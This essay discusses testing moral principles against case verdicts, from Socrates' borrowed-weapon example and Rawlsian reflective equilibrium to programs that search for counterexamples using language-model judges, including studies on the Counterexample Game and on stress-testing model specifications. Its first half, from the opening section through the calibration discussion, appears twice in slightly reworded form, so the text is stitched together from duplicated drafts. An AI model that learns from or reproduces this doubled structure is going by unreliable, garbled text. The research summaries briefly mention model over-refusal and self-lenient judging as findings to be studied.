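# Searching for counterexamples to moral principles when human intuition is the judge

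## How a person's verdict can refute a moral principle

A moral principle is a general claim about what is right, wrong or permissible, such as that people ought to keep their promises or that the best act is always the one with the best results. Because it is general, it has consequences for situations its author never thought about. We can test the principle by describing such a situation and asking whether the consequence is acceptable. Philosophers call this the method of cases and also use it outside ethics. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, a Brains Blog post introducing his own book, Edouard Machery takes as his model Edmund Gettier's attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but do not know what they believe. A similar example is someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock. If Gettier's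 descriptions are coherent and readers are right that these people lack knowledge, the definition fails.

Here, a case is a description of a real or imagined situation. The judge is the person who says what is right or wrong in it, and their answer is the verdict.

### Socrates and the borrowed weapon

Plato's *Republic* contains an early example. Cephalus, a wealthy old merchant, tells Socrates that the chief use of money is to keep a decent man from cheating anyone or dying in debt. Socrates takes this to imply that justice is telling the truth and returning what one has received. He asks Cephalus to suppose that a friend lends someone weapons while sane, goes mad, and demands them back. Socrates says that returning them would not be just, "as everyone I presume would admit", and neither would telling the friend nothing but the truth while he is in that state. Cephalus agrees at once, which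 refutes the definition. The translator Paul Shorey notes that banks were rare in antiquity and that returning a deposit was the stock example of just conduct, so Socrates found his counterexample in the kind of case that seemed to fit the definition best.

The argument is short enough to write out.

1. If the principle is true, then it is just to return the weapons to the mad friend.
2. It is not just to return the weapons to the mad friend.
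3. Therefore the principle is not true.

The argument has a valid form, in which A implies B, B is false, and therefore A is false. In a commentary hosted by LibreTexts, Sean McAleer compares it with reasoning that it cannot be raining because rain would wet the sidewalk and the sidewalk is dry. But Cephalus has to accept the conclusion only if he accepts both premises, and McAleer points out that Cephalus had more ways to avoid the conclusion than he noticed.

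Cephalus could have kept the definition and changed his mind about the weapons, which philosophers call biting the bullet. McAleer finds this less plausible, since most of us are surer of particular moral judgments than of general principles. Or Cephalus could have denied that the definition has the consequence Socrates drew from it. McAleer illustrates this with a man who complains that a good friend would have helped him move house. The friend replies that he was in hospital, donating a kidney. The man should have said that a good friend *who was able to* would have helped, and with that condition the missing help no longer proves a lack of friendship. Finally, Cephalus could have said that his definition holds for the most part. Aristotle thought that moral truths were like that, while Kant insisted that moral principles hold without exception. A principle that holds for the most part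 survives a single counterexample, and refuting it would take a good many.

The description of the case can also be at fault. Socrates never says what the mad friend would do with the weapons. Cephalus assumes the friend would be dangerous, as readers have done ever since. A reader who pictured an ornamental sword and a harmless delusion might well say that the man should have his property back. That reader would not be contradicting Cephalus, because they would be judging different situations. So when a judge's verdict clashes with a principle, the problem may be the principle, the judge, or what the judge imagined from the description.

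In the dialogue everyone blames the principle, and a series of repairs follows. Cephalus leaves to attend to the sacrifices, and his son Polemarchus takes over, claiming that justice is giving each person what is due to him. Friends owe friends good and not harm, so one should not return even a deposit of gold if doing so would hurt a friend. This version fits the verdict about the weapons and still requires people to repay ordinary debts. Socrates then objects that people often mistake bad men for friends and good men for enemies, so Polemarchus's principle would require them to injure good people. Polemarchus protests that the reasoning cannot be right, and redefines a friend as someone who both seems good and is good. At each step the speakers have to change the principle to fit a verdict, which is the result people hope for when they collect hard cases.

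### Rejections, genuine and spurious

Let P be a principle, c a case and J a judge. P(c) is the verdict that the principle implies for the case, and J(c) is the verdict that the judge gives after reading the case's description. When J(c) differs from P(c), J(c) is a rejection of the principle on that case. In the borrowed weapons case, P(c) is "just" and J(c) is "not just". A rejection does not by itself show whether the principle or the judge is right.

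A genuine refutation is a rejection that rests on morally relevant features of the case, so that the principle is false or at least incomplete. A spurious rejection is one that comes from a misreading or from a morally irrelevant feature, and it gives no reason to change the principle. Suppose that the principle is to return what one has borrowed when the owner asks for it. A neighbour who is cooking dinner shouts over the fence for the kitchen knife she lent, which still has red stains from the beetroot the borrower was slicing. A judge who skims the story, catches the shouting and the red blade, and answers that nobody should give her the knife has rejected the principle. He has also misread the story. His rejection looks just like Cephalus's on paper, since in both J(c) ≠ P(c), but nothing about borrowing follows from it. (The principle may still be false for other reasons. A spurious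 rejection does not vindicate it.)

Machery calls the parts of a case that bear on the philosophical question its target content, and the irrelevant parts its superficial content. Two versions of Gettier's example can have different characters and props but the same target content. Spurious rejections often result from a case's superficial content.

In ethics, though, it can be hard to sort the content of a case into these two categories without begging the question. Suppose a defender of property thinks that the owner's state of mind has no bearing on whether a thing is his. He will count the friend's madness as superficial content and call Cephalus's verdict confused, while Cephalus thinks the madness decides the matter. They disagree about which features are morally relevant, which is a large part of what the principle was supposed to settle. For this reason, and because philosophers dispute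 what makes a moral verdict mistaken, the two definitions are provisional.

### Giving up the verdict instead

The American political philosopher John Rawls made changing one's mind about the case part of his method. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) looks for principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if none of them knew their own place in society. He then checks these principles against our most confident moral convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He treats these convictions as "provisional fixed points" that any account of justice has to fit. We are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, and there he hopes the principles will guide us. When principles and convictions clash, Rawls writes, "we have a choice". We can modify the account of the agreement that produced the principles, or we can revise the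 judgment, because even the fixed points are open to revision. We go back and forth until principles and judgments match, which Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. He adds that it may not last, since further cases can upset it.

Rawls coined the phrase "reflective equilibrium." Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, traces the idea to Nelson Goodman's account of how people justify rules of inductive inference, and complains that later writers have given the term meanings Rawls did not. For testing principles by cases, the important part is that either the principle or the verdict may be revised.

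Rawls counts only considered judgments, those a person makes in conditions where the moral sense is least likely to go wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this means that the judge has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly: he knows the relevant facts, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from the answer. Rawls had a similar idea in 1951, when he wrote of "competent judges". A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), also excludes judgments that a person makes with hesitation and those that change over time. The beetroot verdict would be excluded because the judge had not taken in the facts.

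The handout gives examples of why the filters are open to doubt. Moral outrage may track a serious wrong better than a calm mood does, in which case discarding angry people's verdicts throws away evidence. Excluding people with something to gain seems to bias the method against ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue their own interest. A calm, informed and disinterested person could also, in principle, be confident that killing at random is morally required, and Rawls's conditions would admit that judgment. Defenders of the method reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, that its justification comes from the long process of comparing judgments with principles, arguments and other theories, and that the filters shouldn't be expected to provide it in advance.

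When a principle and a verdict clash, we still have to decide which to change. The handout mentions three answers: choose arbitrarily, make the change that seems most plausible, or make the change that is in fact most plausible. The last sounds best, but a person can only follow it by doing what seems most plausible to him, so in practice it gives him no more guidance than the second. Edward (2023), in *Reflective equilibrium in political philosophy and its critics*, puts the usual practice as a rule of thumb: if a theory conflicts with most of our considered judgments, the theory must change, but if it conflicts with only a few, we may drop those judgments instead. That is sensible when the judgments are a fair sample of the ones we hold. If someone chose the cases to embarrass the theory, the share that conflict with it doesn't show what share of all our considered judgments do.

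A further difficulty is that we can't assess a principle and the verdicts against it independently. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, observes that our confidence in a set of observations depends partly on how persuasively a theory identifies some of them as noise, while our confidence in the theory depends on the observations it takes seriously. In science, successful prediction keeps this from being circular. A defender of principle P who dismisses J(c) as noise can point to all the cases where P and the judge agree, but can rarely offer a prediction that anything other than a judge's disagreement could show to be false.

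### A judge without an answer key

People in computing rely on two kinds of judge whose mistakes others can catch without first settling anything controversial. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an output that the programmer wrote down beforehand. A checker can have a bug and a programmer can write down the wrong output, but other people can run a second checker on the same proof or work out the output by hand. If someone claims that the cube root of 729 is 8, anyone can quickly multiply 8 by 8 by 8, get 512, and see that he is wrong. McAleer uses the cube root as an example of a question on which, if two people disagree, at least one is mistaken. He contrasts it with whether broccoli tastes good, and suggests that questions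 about justice will seem to many thoughtful people to lie somewhere between.

Nobody can recompute J(c) in that way. Machery argues that verdicts on philosophical cases are ordinary judgments, like those people make when reading a newspaper or a novel, and not the products of a special kind of intuition, as many of his colleagues believe. If he is right, a verdict on a case is about as good as the judge's everyday judgment of a situation he has only read about. In everyday life, however, experience often corrects our judgments. The Brains Blog's *The Reliability of Case Judgments* argues that a person whose first idea of a fish includes dolphins can learn better from experience, whereas someone who analyses a concept from the armchair has only his starting beliefs. No similar observation can show whether it was unjust to keep the friend's weapons.

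Several philosophers have turned this into a general complaint. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, reports that Robert Cummins, Jonathan Weinberg and Avner Baz hold that philosophical intuitions cannot be calibrated, whereas a thermometer can be put in melting ice, where we already know what it should read. They conclude that we cannot rule out deep distortion in theories that rest on intuitions. There is a reply to scepticism this broad. Strohminger, in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, a review of Machery's book, notes that Machery defines the method of cases so broadly that it seems to cover his own judgments about what the survey evidence shows. His argument would then forbid him to rely on those judgments. I think this reply works against a blanket ban on verdicts but does little to support any particular verdict.

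## How a person's verdict can refute a moral principle

A moral principle is a general claim about what is right, wrong or permissible, such as that people ought to keep their promises or that the best act is always the one with the best results. Because it is general, a principle has consequences for situations its author never considered. One can test it by describing such a situation and asking whether the consequence is acceptable. Philosophers call this the method of cases, and they also use it outside ethics. Edouard Machery, introducing his book in The Brains Blog's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, takes as his model Edmund Gettier's attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but do not know the thing they believe. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock is a similar case. If Gettier's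 descriptions are coherent and readers are right that these people lack knowledge, the definition fails.

Here, a case is a description of a real or imagined situation. A verdict is a person's answer about what is right or wrong in a case, and that person is the judge.

### Socrates and the borrowed weapon

Plato's *Republic* contains an early example. Cephalus remarks that the chief use of money is to keep a decent man from cheating anyone or dying in debt. Socrates takes this to imply that justice is telling the truth and giving back what one has received. He then asks Cephalus to suppose that a friend lends someone weapons while in his right mind, goes mad, and demands them back. Socrates says that returning them would not be just, "as everyone I presume would admit", and neither would telling a man in that state nothing but the truth. Cephalus agrees at once, and his verdict refutes the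 definition. The translator Paul Shorey notes that banks were rare in antiquity and that returning a deposit was the stock example of just conduct, so Socrates took his counterexample from the kind of case the definition seemed to fit best.

The argument is short enough to write out.

1. If the principle is true, then it is just to return the weapons to the mad friend.
2. It is not just to return the weapons to the mad friend.
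3. Therefore the principle is not true.

The argument is valid because if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false. Sean McAleer, in a commentary hosted by LibreTexts, compares it to reasoning that it can't be raining because rain would wet the sidewalk and the sidewalk is dry. But Cephalus has to accept the conclusion only if he accepts both premises, and McAleer points out that Cephalus had more ways to resist it than he noticed.

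Cephalus could have kept the definition and changed his mind about the weapons, which philosophers call biting the bullet. McAleer finds this less plausible, since most of us are surer of particular moral judgments than of general principles. Cephalus could also have denied that the definition has the consequence Socrates drew from it. McAleer illustrates this with a man who complains that a good friend would have helped him move house, when the friend was in hospital donating a kidney. The man should have said that a good friend *who was able to* would have helped, and with that condition added, the missing help no longer proves a lack of friendship. Finally, Cephalus could have said that his definition holds for the most part. Aristotle thought that moral truths were like that, while Kant insisted that moral principles hold without exception. Refuting a principle that holds for the most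 part would take many contrary cases.

The description of the case can also be at fault. Socrates never says what the mad friend would do with the weapons, and Cephalus presumably imagines the danger himself, as most readers do. A reader who pictured an ornamental sword and a harmless delusion might well answer that the man should have his property back. That reader would not be contradicting Cephalus, because they would be judging different situations. So when a judge's verdict clashes with a principle, the problem may be the principle, the judge, or what the description led the judge to imagine.

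In the dialogue everyone blames the principle, and a series of repairs follows. Cephalus leaves, and his son Polemarchus claims instead that justice is giving each person what is due to him. Friends owe friends good and not harm, so one should not return even a deposit of gold if doing so would hurt a friend. This fits the verdict about the weapons and still requires people to repay ordinary debts. Socrates then objects that people often mistake bad men for friends and good men for enemies, so following the principle would lead them to injure good men. Polemarchus protests that the reasoning cannot be right, and redefines a friend as someone who both seems good and is good. Each time, he rewrites the principle because he is unwilling to give up a verdict that conflicts with it.

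### Rejections, genuine and spurious

Let P be a principle, c a case and J a judge. P(c) is the verdict the principle implies for the case, and J(c) is the verdict the judge gives after reading its description. When the two differ, the judge rejects the principle on that case. For the borrowed weapons, P(c) is "just" and J(c) is "not just". A rejection doesn't by itself show whether the principle or the judge is right.

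A genuine refutation is a rejection that rests on morally relevant features of the case, so that the principle is false or at least incomplete. A spurious rejection is one that comes from a misreading or from a morally irrelevant feature, and it gives no reason to change the principle. Suppose that the principle is to return what one has borrowed when the owner asks for it. A neighbour who is cooking dinner shouts over the fence for the kitchen knife she lent, which still has red stains from the beetroot the borrower was slicing. A judge who skims the story, catches the shouting and the red blade, and answers that nobody should give her the knife has rejected the principle. He has also misread the story. On paper his rejection looks just like Cephalus's, since in both J(c) ≠ P(c), but nothing about borrowing follows from it. (The principle may still be false for other reasons. A spurious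 rejection does not vindicate it.)

Machery distinguishes a case's target content, which bears on the philosophical question, from its superficial content, which doesn't. Two versions of Gettier's example can have different characters and props but the same target content. Spurious rejections are often caused by superficial content.

In ethics, though, it can be hard to sort the content of a case in this way without begging the question. A strict defender of property might think that an owner's state of mind has no bearing on whether he should get his things back. He would then class the friend's madness as superficial content and Cephalus's verdict as a muddle, whereas Cephalus thinks the madness decides the matter. They disagree about which features are morally relevant, and that is a large part of what people want a moral principle to tell them. The two definitions are provisional for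 this reason, and because philosophers dispute what makes a moral verdict mistaken.

### Giving up the verdict instead

The American political philosopher John Rawls made changing one's mind about a case part of his method. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he looks for principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if none of them knew their own place in society. He then checks these principles against the moral convictions we hold most confidently, for instance that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. These convictions are "provisional fixed points" that any account of justice has to fit. We are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, and there he hopes the principles will guide us. When principles and convictions clash, Rawls writes, "we have a choice". We can modify the account of the agreement that produced the principles, or we can revise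 the judgment, because even the fixed points are open to revision. We go back and forth until principles and judgments match, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. It may not last, since further cases can upset it.

Rawls coined the term "reflective equilibrium". Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, traces the idea to Nelson Goodman's account of how people justify rules of inductive inference, and complains that later writers have given the term meanings Rawls did not. For testing principles by cases, the important part is that people may revise both their principles and their verdicts about cases.

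Rawls admits only considered judgments, those a person makes in conditions where the moral sense is least likely to go wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the judge must have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly, which means that he knows the relevant facts, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from the answer. Rawls had already described "competent judges" in a similar way in 1951. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), also excludes judgments that a person makes with hesitation and those that change over time. These conditions would exclude the beetroot verdict, because the judge had not taken in the facts.

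The filters are open to doubt, and the handout gives some good examples. Morally outraged people may recognize a serious wrong better than calm people do, in which case discarding their verdicts throws away evidence. Excluding people with something to gain seems to bias the method against ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue their own interest. Other critics think the filters are too weak. A calm, informed and disinterested person could in principle be confident that killing at random is morally required, and Rawls's conditions would admit that judgment. Defenders reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that justification comes from the long comparison with principles, arguments and other theories, and that nobody can decide in advance which judgments to admit without assuming some of the answers.

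None of this settles whether to revise the principle or the verdict when they conflict. The handout mentions three possibilities: choose arbitrarily, make the change that seems most plausible, or make the change that is in fact most plausible. A person can attempt the third only by doing the second. *Reflective equilibrium in political philosophy and its critics* (Edward, 2023) gives a rule of thumb. If a theory conflicts with most of our considered judgments, the theory must change, and if it agrees with most and conflicts with a few, we may drop the few. That is sensible when the judgments are a fair sample of the ones we hold. Ten conflicts among cases chosen to conflict with the theory are weaker evidence against it than ten among unselected cases.

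Judgments and theory also depend on each other for support. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, observes that our confidence in a set of observations depends partly on how persuasively a theory identifies some of them as noise, while our confidence in the theory depends on our confidence in the observations behind it. In science, successful prediction helps to break this circle. A defender of principle P who dismisses J(c) as noise can point to all the cases where P and the judge agree, but to test a new prediction of P, he has to ask a judge again.

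### A judge without an answer key

Mathematicians and programmers have a different kind of judge. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an output the programmer wrote down beforehand. Both can be wrong, since a checker can have a bug and a programmer can write down the wrong output. But other people can catch such mistakes without first settling anything controversial, by running a second checker on the same proof or working out the output by hand. If someone claims that the cube root of 729 is 8, anyone can multiply 8 by 8 by 8, get 512, and see that the claim is wrong. McAleer uses the cube root of 729 as an example of a question on which, if two people disagree, at least one is mistaken. He contrasts it with whether broccoli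 is delicious, and suggests that many thoughtful people will think questions about justice lie somewhere in between.

Nobody can recompute J(c) in that way. Machery argues that verdicts on philosophical cases are ordinary judgments, like those people make when reading a newspaper article or a novel, and he rejects many colleagues' view that they come from a special kind of intuition. If he is right, a verdict on a case is about as good as the judge's everyday judgment of a situation he has only read about. But experience often corrects everyday judgments. Someone who at first counts dolphins as fish can learn better, whereas armchair analysis has only the starting beliefs to go on, according to The Brains Blog's *The Reliability of Case Judgments*. No observation comparable to dissecting a dolphin would show whether it was unjust to return the friend's weapons.

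We calibrate a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, where we already know what it should read. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, reports that Robert Cummins, Jonathan Weinberg and Avner Baz think nobody can do the same for philosophical intuitions, and that we therefore cannot rule out that the theories we build on them are deeply distorted. Scepticism this broad has its own problems. Strohminger, in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, a review of Machery's book, notes that he defines the method of cases so liberally that it seems to cover his own judgments about what surveys of people's verdicts show, and his argument would then forbid him to rely on those judgments. Her objection counts against a blanket ban on verdicts but does little to support any particular one. She also writes that to check whether our concept of knowledge is a good one, we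 would need some knowledge about knowledge as a benchmark, and getting it would amount to doing epistemology. In the same way, anyone who wanted an answer key for a moral case would have to settle the moral question first.

Some errors can be detected without an answer key. A judge who calls an act wrong on Monday and permissible on Friday, given the same description, has made at least one mistake. If two judges disagree and the question has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. But these checks can't detect a mistake that every judge makes every time, because the verdicts all agree.

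Such mistakes may also be most common in the cases where the test relies most on the judge. According to the LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) of Machery's book, he argues that rival theories agree about everyday cases, so philosophers must turn to strange ones to tell the theories apart. These cases separate features that normally go together, and he argues that their strangeness makes the verdicts unreliable. Someone looking for rejections of a principle will drift towards such cases, because ordinary ones yield so few. This leaves open whether searching harder mostly reveals truths about the principle or flaws in the judge, and how one could tell.

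## How programs search for counterexamples

A program can write thousands of cases and submit each one to a judge. This already works well for questions a machine can settle. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) describes a search through combinations of axioms about how preferences among single objects should extend to sets of objects. The program translated each combination into a logical formula, and a solver determined, without human judgment, whether any ranking of sets could satisfy all the axioms at once. The search found 84 minimal combinations that no ranking can satisfy, some already known and others new.

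A program that searches for counterexamples to a moral principle has to get its verdicts from people, or from language models that stand in for them, because no solver can determine whether, for example, it is wrong to keep a friend's weapons.

### The loop

Take a principle P and a judge J, with P(c) and J(c) standing, as before, for their verdicts on a case c. The search then runs like this:

1. Propose: write some new cases, using the list of kept cases as a guide. In the first round the list is empty.
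2. Filter: discard duplicates, cases that make no sense, and cases about which P implies nothing.
3. Judge: for each remaining case, work out P(c) and obtain J(c).
4. Keep: add the case to the list if J(c) ≠ P(c).
5. Repeat from step 1. Some versions first repair P so that it fits the judge's verdicts, and then attack the repaired version.

Suppose P is the principle that people should return what they have borrowed when the owner asks for it. The program writes 50 cases, and the judge rejects P in two of them: a drunk man wants his car keys back, and a man in the middle of a shouting match wants his hunting rifle. The program uses these two cases to guide the next round, which consists mostly of owners in a dangerous state, and the judge rejects P far more often. If the program then adds "unless returning it would put someone in danger", roughly as Polemarchus revised his father's definition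 of justice in Plato's *Republic*, it can start searching for counterexamples to the new clause.

Step 3 requires two judgments, because someone also has to work out what P implies about the case. A program that gets P(c) wrong will keep cases that refute something P doesn't imply. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes tools for research in economic theory and uses a second language model to try to refute a claim. The model's output is only a lead until a person confirms it.

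Search pressure is how strongly a search selects for cases on which the judge rejects P. It increases with the number of candidates. If a judge would reject P on one case in a hundred, a program that tries 20 random cases has about an 18% chance of finding a rejection, and one that tries 300 has about a 95% chance. Feedback adds to the pressure, since a program given the cases that led to rejections can write more like them. Developers can add still more by training the model that writes the cases, rewarding it for each rejection, after which it tends to write such cases even without examples in its prompt.

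Rhodes (2026), in *Penumbra*, measured how much feedback improves a search for borderline breaches of written obligations, such as a financial adviser's duty not to leave out material information. The program edits an answer, at first by only a few words, until the combined verdict of two judging models changes. When it spread 309 candidates evenly over 24 obligations, it found a borderline case for 24 combinations of an obligation and a way of breaching it. When it instead used earlier results to favour the obligations that had needed the fewest candidates per success, and to avoid combinations it had already solved, it found 35 with the same number of candidates and reached 24 after 181.

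The feedback also has to reward borderline cases if the search is meant to find them. Rhodes ran a more conventional loop, which rewards evasion and novelty, on eleven obligations. The judging models disagreed on 13.3% of its output in the first round, 3.8% in the fourth and 10% in the fifth. The loop was moving away from borderline cases because its reward did not favor them.

### The Counterexample Game

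Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game in which one player proposes a definition, another looks for counterexamples, and the first tries to fix the definition. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models play it with 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, including friend, game, sandwich, lying and consenting. Drucker, an academic philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition of each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for friend. One copy of a model then described a concrete scenario that the definition would misclassify, another copy revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. Drucker and Mahowald instructed the revising copy not to switch to a different concept, trivialise the definition or merely list exceptions.

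In some chains of counterexample and repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In others, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the study, produced both the counterexamples and the repairs for ten rounds. The chains totaled 7,200 rounds.

Judges could call a counterexample valid because the definition was too broad (it let in something that isn't an instance of the concept) or too narrow (it left out something that is). They could call it invalid because the definition already handled the scenario correctly, or because the scenario was confusing or irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 3,000 counterexamples this way. Five people, the two authors and three philosophy graduate students, judged 60 from the first few rounds of the Opus chains, without knowing which round each came from.

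The five humans accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples as valid on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Comparing Opus with each human on each counterexample gives 300 pairs of judgments. The two disagreed in 108, and in 96 of those the human rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted.

Opus accepted 36 of the counterexamples, but humans rejected these in 96 of 180 verdicts, agreeing with Opus only 47% of the time. Opus rejected the other 24, and humans disagreed in just 12 of 120 verdicts. A rejection from Opus was therefore a good reason to discard a counterexample, but one it accepted was still slightly more likely to be rejected than accepted in a given human verdict. Opus had also written the counterexamples itself, which may have made it a lenient judge of them.

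Any two of the humans gave the same answer on 57% to 78% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across the ten pairs, which is fair agreement at best. Kappa between Opus and the humans' majority verdict was 0.42, higher than for any two humans. This is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's, and kappa does not measure the direction of errors, which was the same for nearly all of the model's.

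Some counterexamples were good. Against the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, a model described a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself, and everyone accepted that poker is still a game. Another case was meant to show that neighbours need not live close together. It described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away, and everyone rejected it because two miles can be close in the countryside. Opinions differed on children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus said it was a game that the definition wrongly excluded, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage, but four of the five humans said it was not a game. The humans also disagreed about whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" is accusing her child of something.

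Longer chains did not help. In the mixed-model chains, the share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% at the start to 9% after 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, also rated by Opus, stopped rising after the second repair. In the Opus chains, 69% of the first counterexamples were valid, compared with 17% to 30% of those from the sixth onwards. Showing the models the chain's full history made almost no difference.

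Part of this decline is to be expected if the repairs were working, since the crude opening definitions had obvious flaws and the early repairs removed them. But the models kept producing a counterexample every round, and by the end even a judge roughly twice as lenient as the humans rejected about nine in ten. The loop had no step for discarding spurious counterexamples, so they went straight to the repairing model and could change the definition as easily as genuine ones. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that many repairs addressed "phantom problems", which would explain why the definitions turned into lists of special cases.

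The experiment provides limited evidence about moral principles. A few of the concepts, such as lying, cheating and consenting, matter to ethics, but the judges decided whether a word applied to a situation, not whether anything was wrong. Two people can agree that a white lie is a lie and disagree about whether telling it is permissible. Difficulty also varied by concept (Opus accepted 55% of its own counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" and 12% for "mistake"), so there is little reason to expect the same figures for principles about promises or killing. The human verdicts cover only early rounds, so the evidence for the long decline comes from the model judge alone. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people write counterexamples under the same conditions, so the study doesn't show whether human philosophers would have done better over 50 quick rounds.

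Search pressure in the experiment was also low. The models wrote one counterexample per round, and all the judging came afterwards, so they never learned how the judges had ruled. The 32% therefore came from models that were trying to find good counterexamples. Models rewarded for each acceptance might well produce a higher figure, but it would be harder to interpret.

### Disagreement in place of a verdict

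Five people can judge 60 counterexamples, but few researchers could pay them to judge 400,000, so language models usually do the judging at that scale. One way to use them is to look for cases on which the models behave differently, without asking whether a principle's verdict is acceptable.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this for model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their language models should behave. They started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had extracted from real conversations with Claude, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, one of three models wrote a user request that forces a trade-off between the two values. In one request, a user presenting to the board in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph, without caveats, saying that moving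 to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half. Because many of the first requests were fairly neutral, the researchers also generated variants in which the user strongly favors one value or the other, which tripled the number of requests. After they removed refusals and incomplete texts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers had a model place every answer on the scale. The disagreement score for a scenario is

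D = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. If half the models score 5 on a value and the other half score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold that Zhang and colleagues set for high disagreement. In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of them.

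To find out whether disagreement between models points to faults in a specification, the researchers had three other models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec, with the majority deciding. They were most interested in scenarios where all five answers failed, because there may be no compliant answer. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. In some of the scenarios where all five failed, the Model Spec seemed to contradict itself. Refusing a request that might have a legitimate research purpose went against the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering it went against the safety rules.

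Disagreement between models is therefore a useful filter, but it is much weaker as a verdict on a principle, since at least one of the five answers passed in about 95% of the high-disagreement scenarios. Rejecting a principle P requires a case c where J(c) ≠ P(c), whereas this method looks for two models M₁ and M₂ whose answers differ on c. If P has a definite verdict on c, at least one of the models has departed from it, but that doesn't make P wrong. If P has no definite verdict, the search has found a gap or an ambiguity. That is useful to whoever is drafting the document, but it doesn't show that the principle gives a clear answer people find unacceptable.

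The three checking models often disagreed about what the Model Spec implied. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%, and agreement among them was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the answer because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it, judging that leaving out established theories sacrifices accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trace most such splits to different readings of the principles, so they concern P(c), what the principles imply in a given case.

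Agreement can mislead too. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and so the scenario had a low disagreement score. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless count it as a conflict within the document, which also tells models to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. (Someone who thinks that the rules on factual accuracy settle the matter will see no conflict.)

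Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that models can disagree even when the document has no defect, because their developers trained them differently or on different versions of it. Comparing models also misses a real defect if every model happens to resolve it the same way. Their own program examined the text instead of the models' behaviour. It split the Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped related rules, and had Claude Opus 5 look for pairs that conflict. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply and no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

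The program reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one of them, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which a program will read. Under one rule the model should return the output without comment, and under another it should point out false premises. When Xie and colleagues asked the same model to report conflicts in the same groups of rules without having to argue for them, it returned 221, of which the reviewers confirmed three. In most of the reports they rejected, an exception, a worked example or some other passage had already dealt with the problem. Requiring an argument raised the share of confirmed reports from 1.4% to 38.5%.

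Rhodes also treats a split between judges as a sign of a borderline case, and tested whether the splits came from the obligations or from the instructions to the judges. Both judging models worked from written checklists. Rhodes had them judge 66 of the split cases again without the checklist. They now agreed on 35 and still disagreed on 30, with one left unclassified. But 37% of the disagreements also disappeared when the models judged the same cases again with the checklist. Rhodes therefore attributes about 17 percentage points of the change to the checklist's wording and the rest to inconsistency. The two models came from one company, and Rhodes did not compare their verdicts with people's.

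### Moral principles as the target

As of early October 2026, no published system appears to run the whole loop against moral principles as such, using people's verdicts about right and wrong to decide which cases to keep. *The Counterexample Game* comes closest. None of the groups discussed here used the judges' verdicts to train the model that writes the cases.

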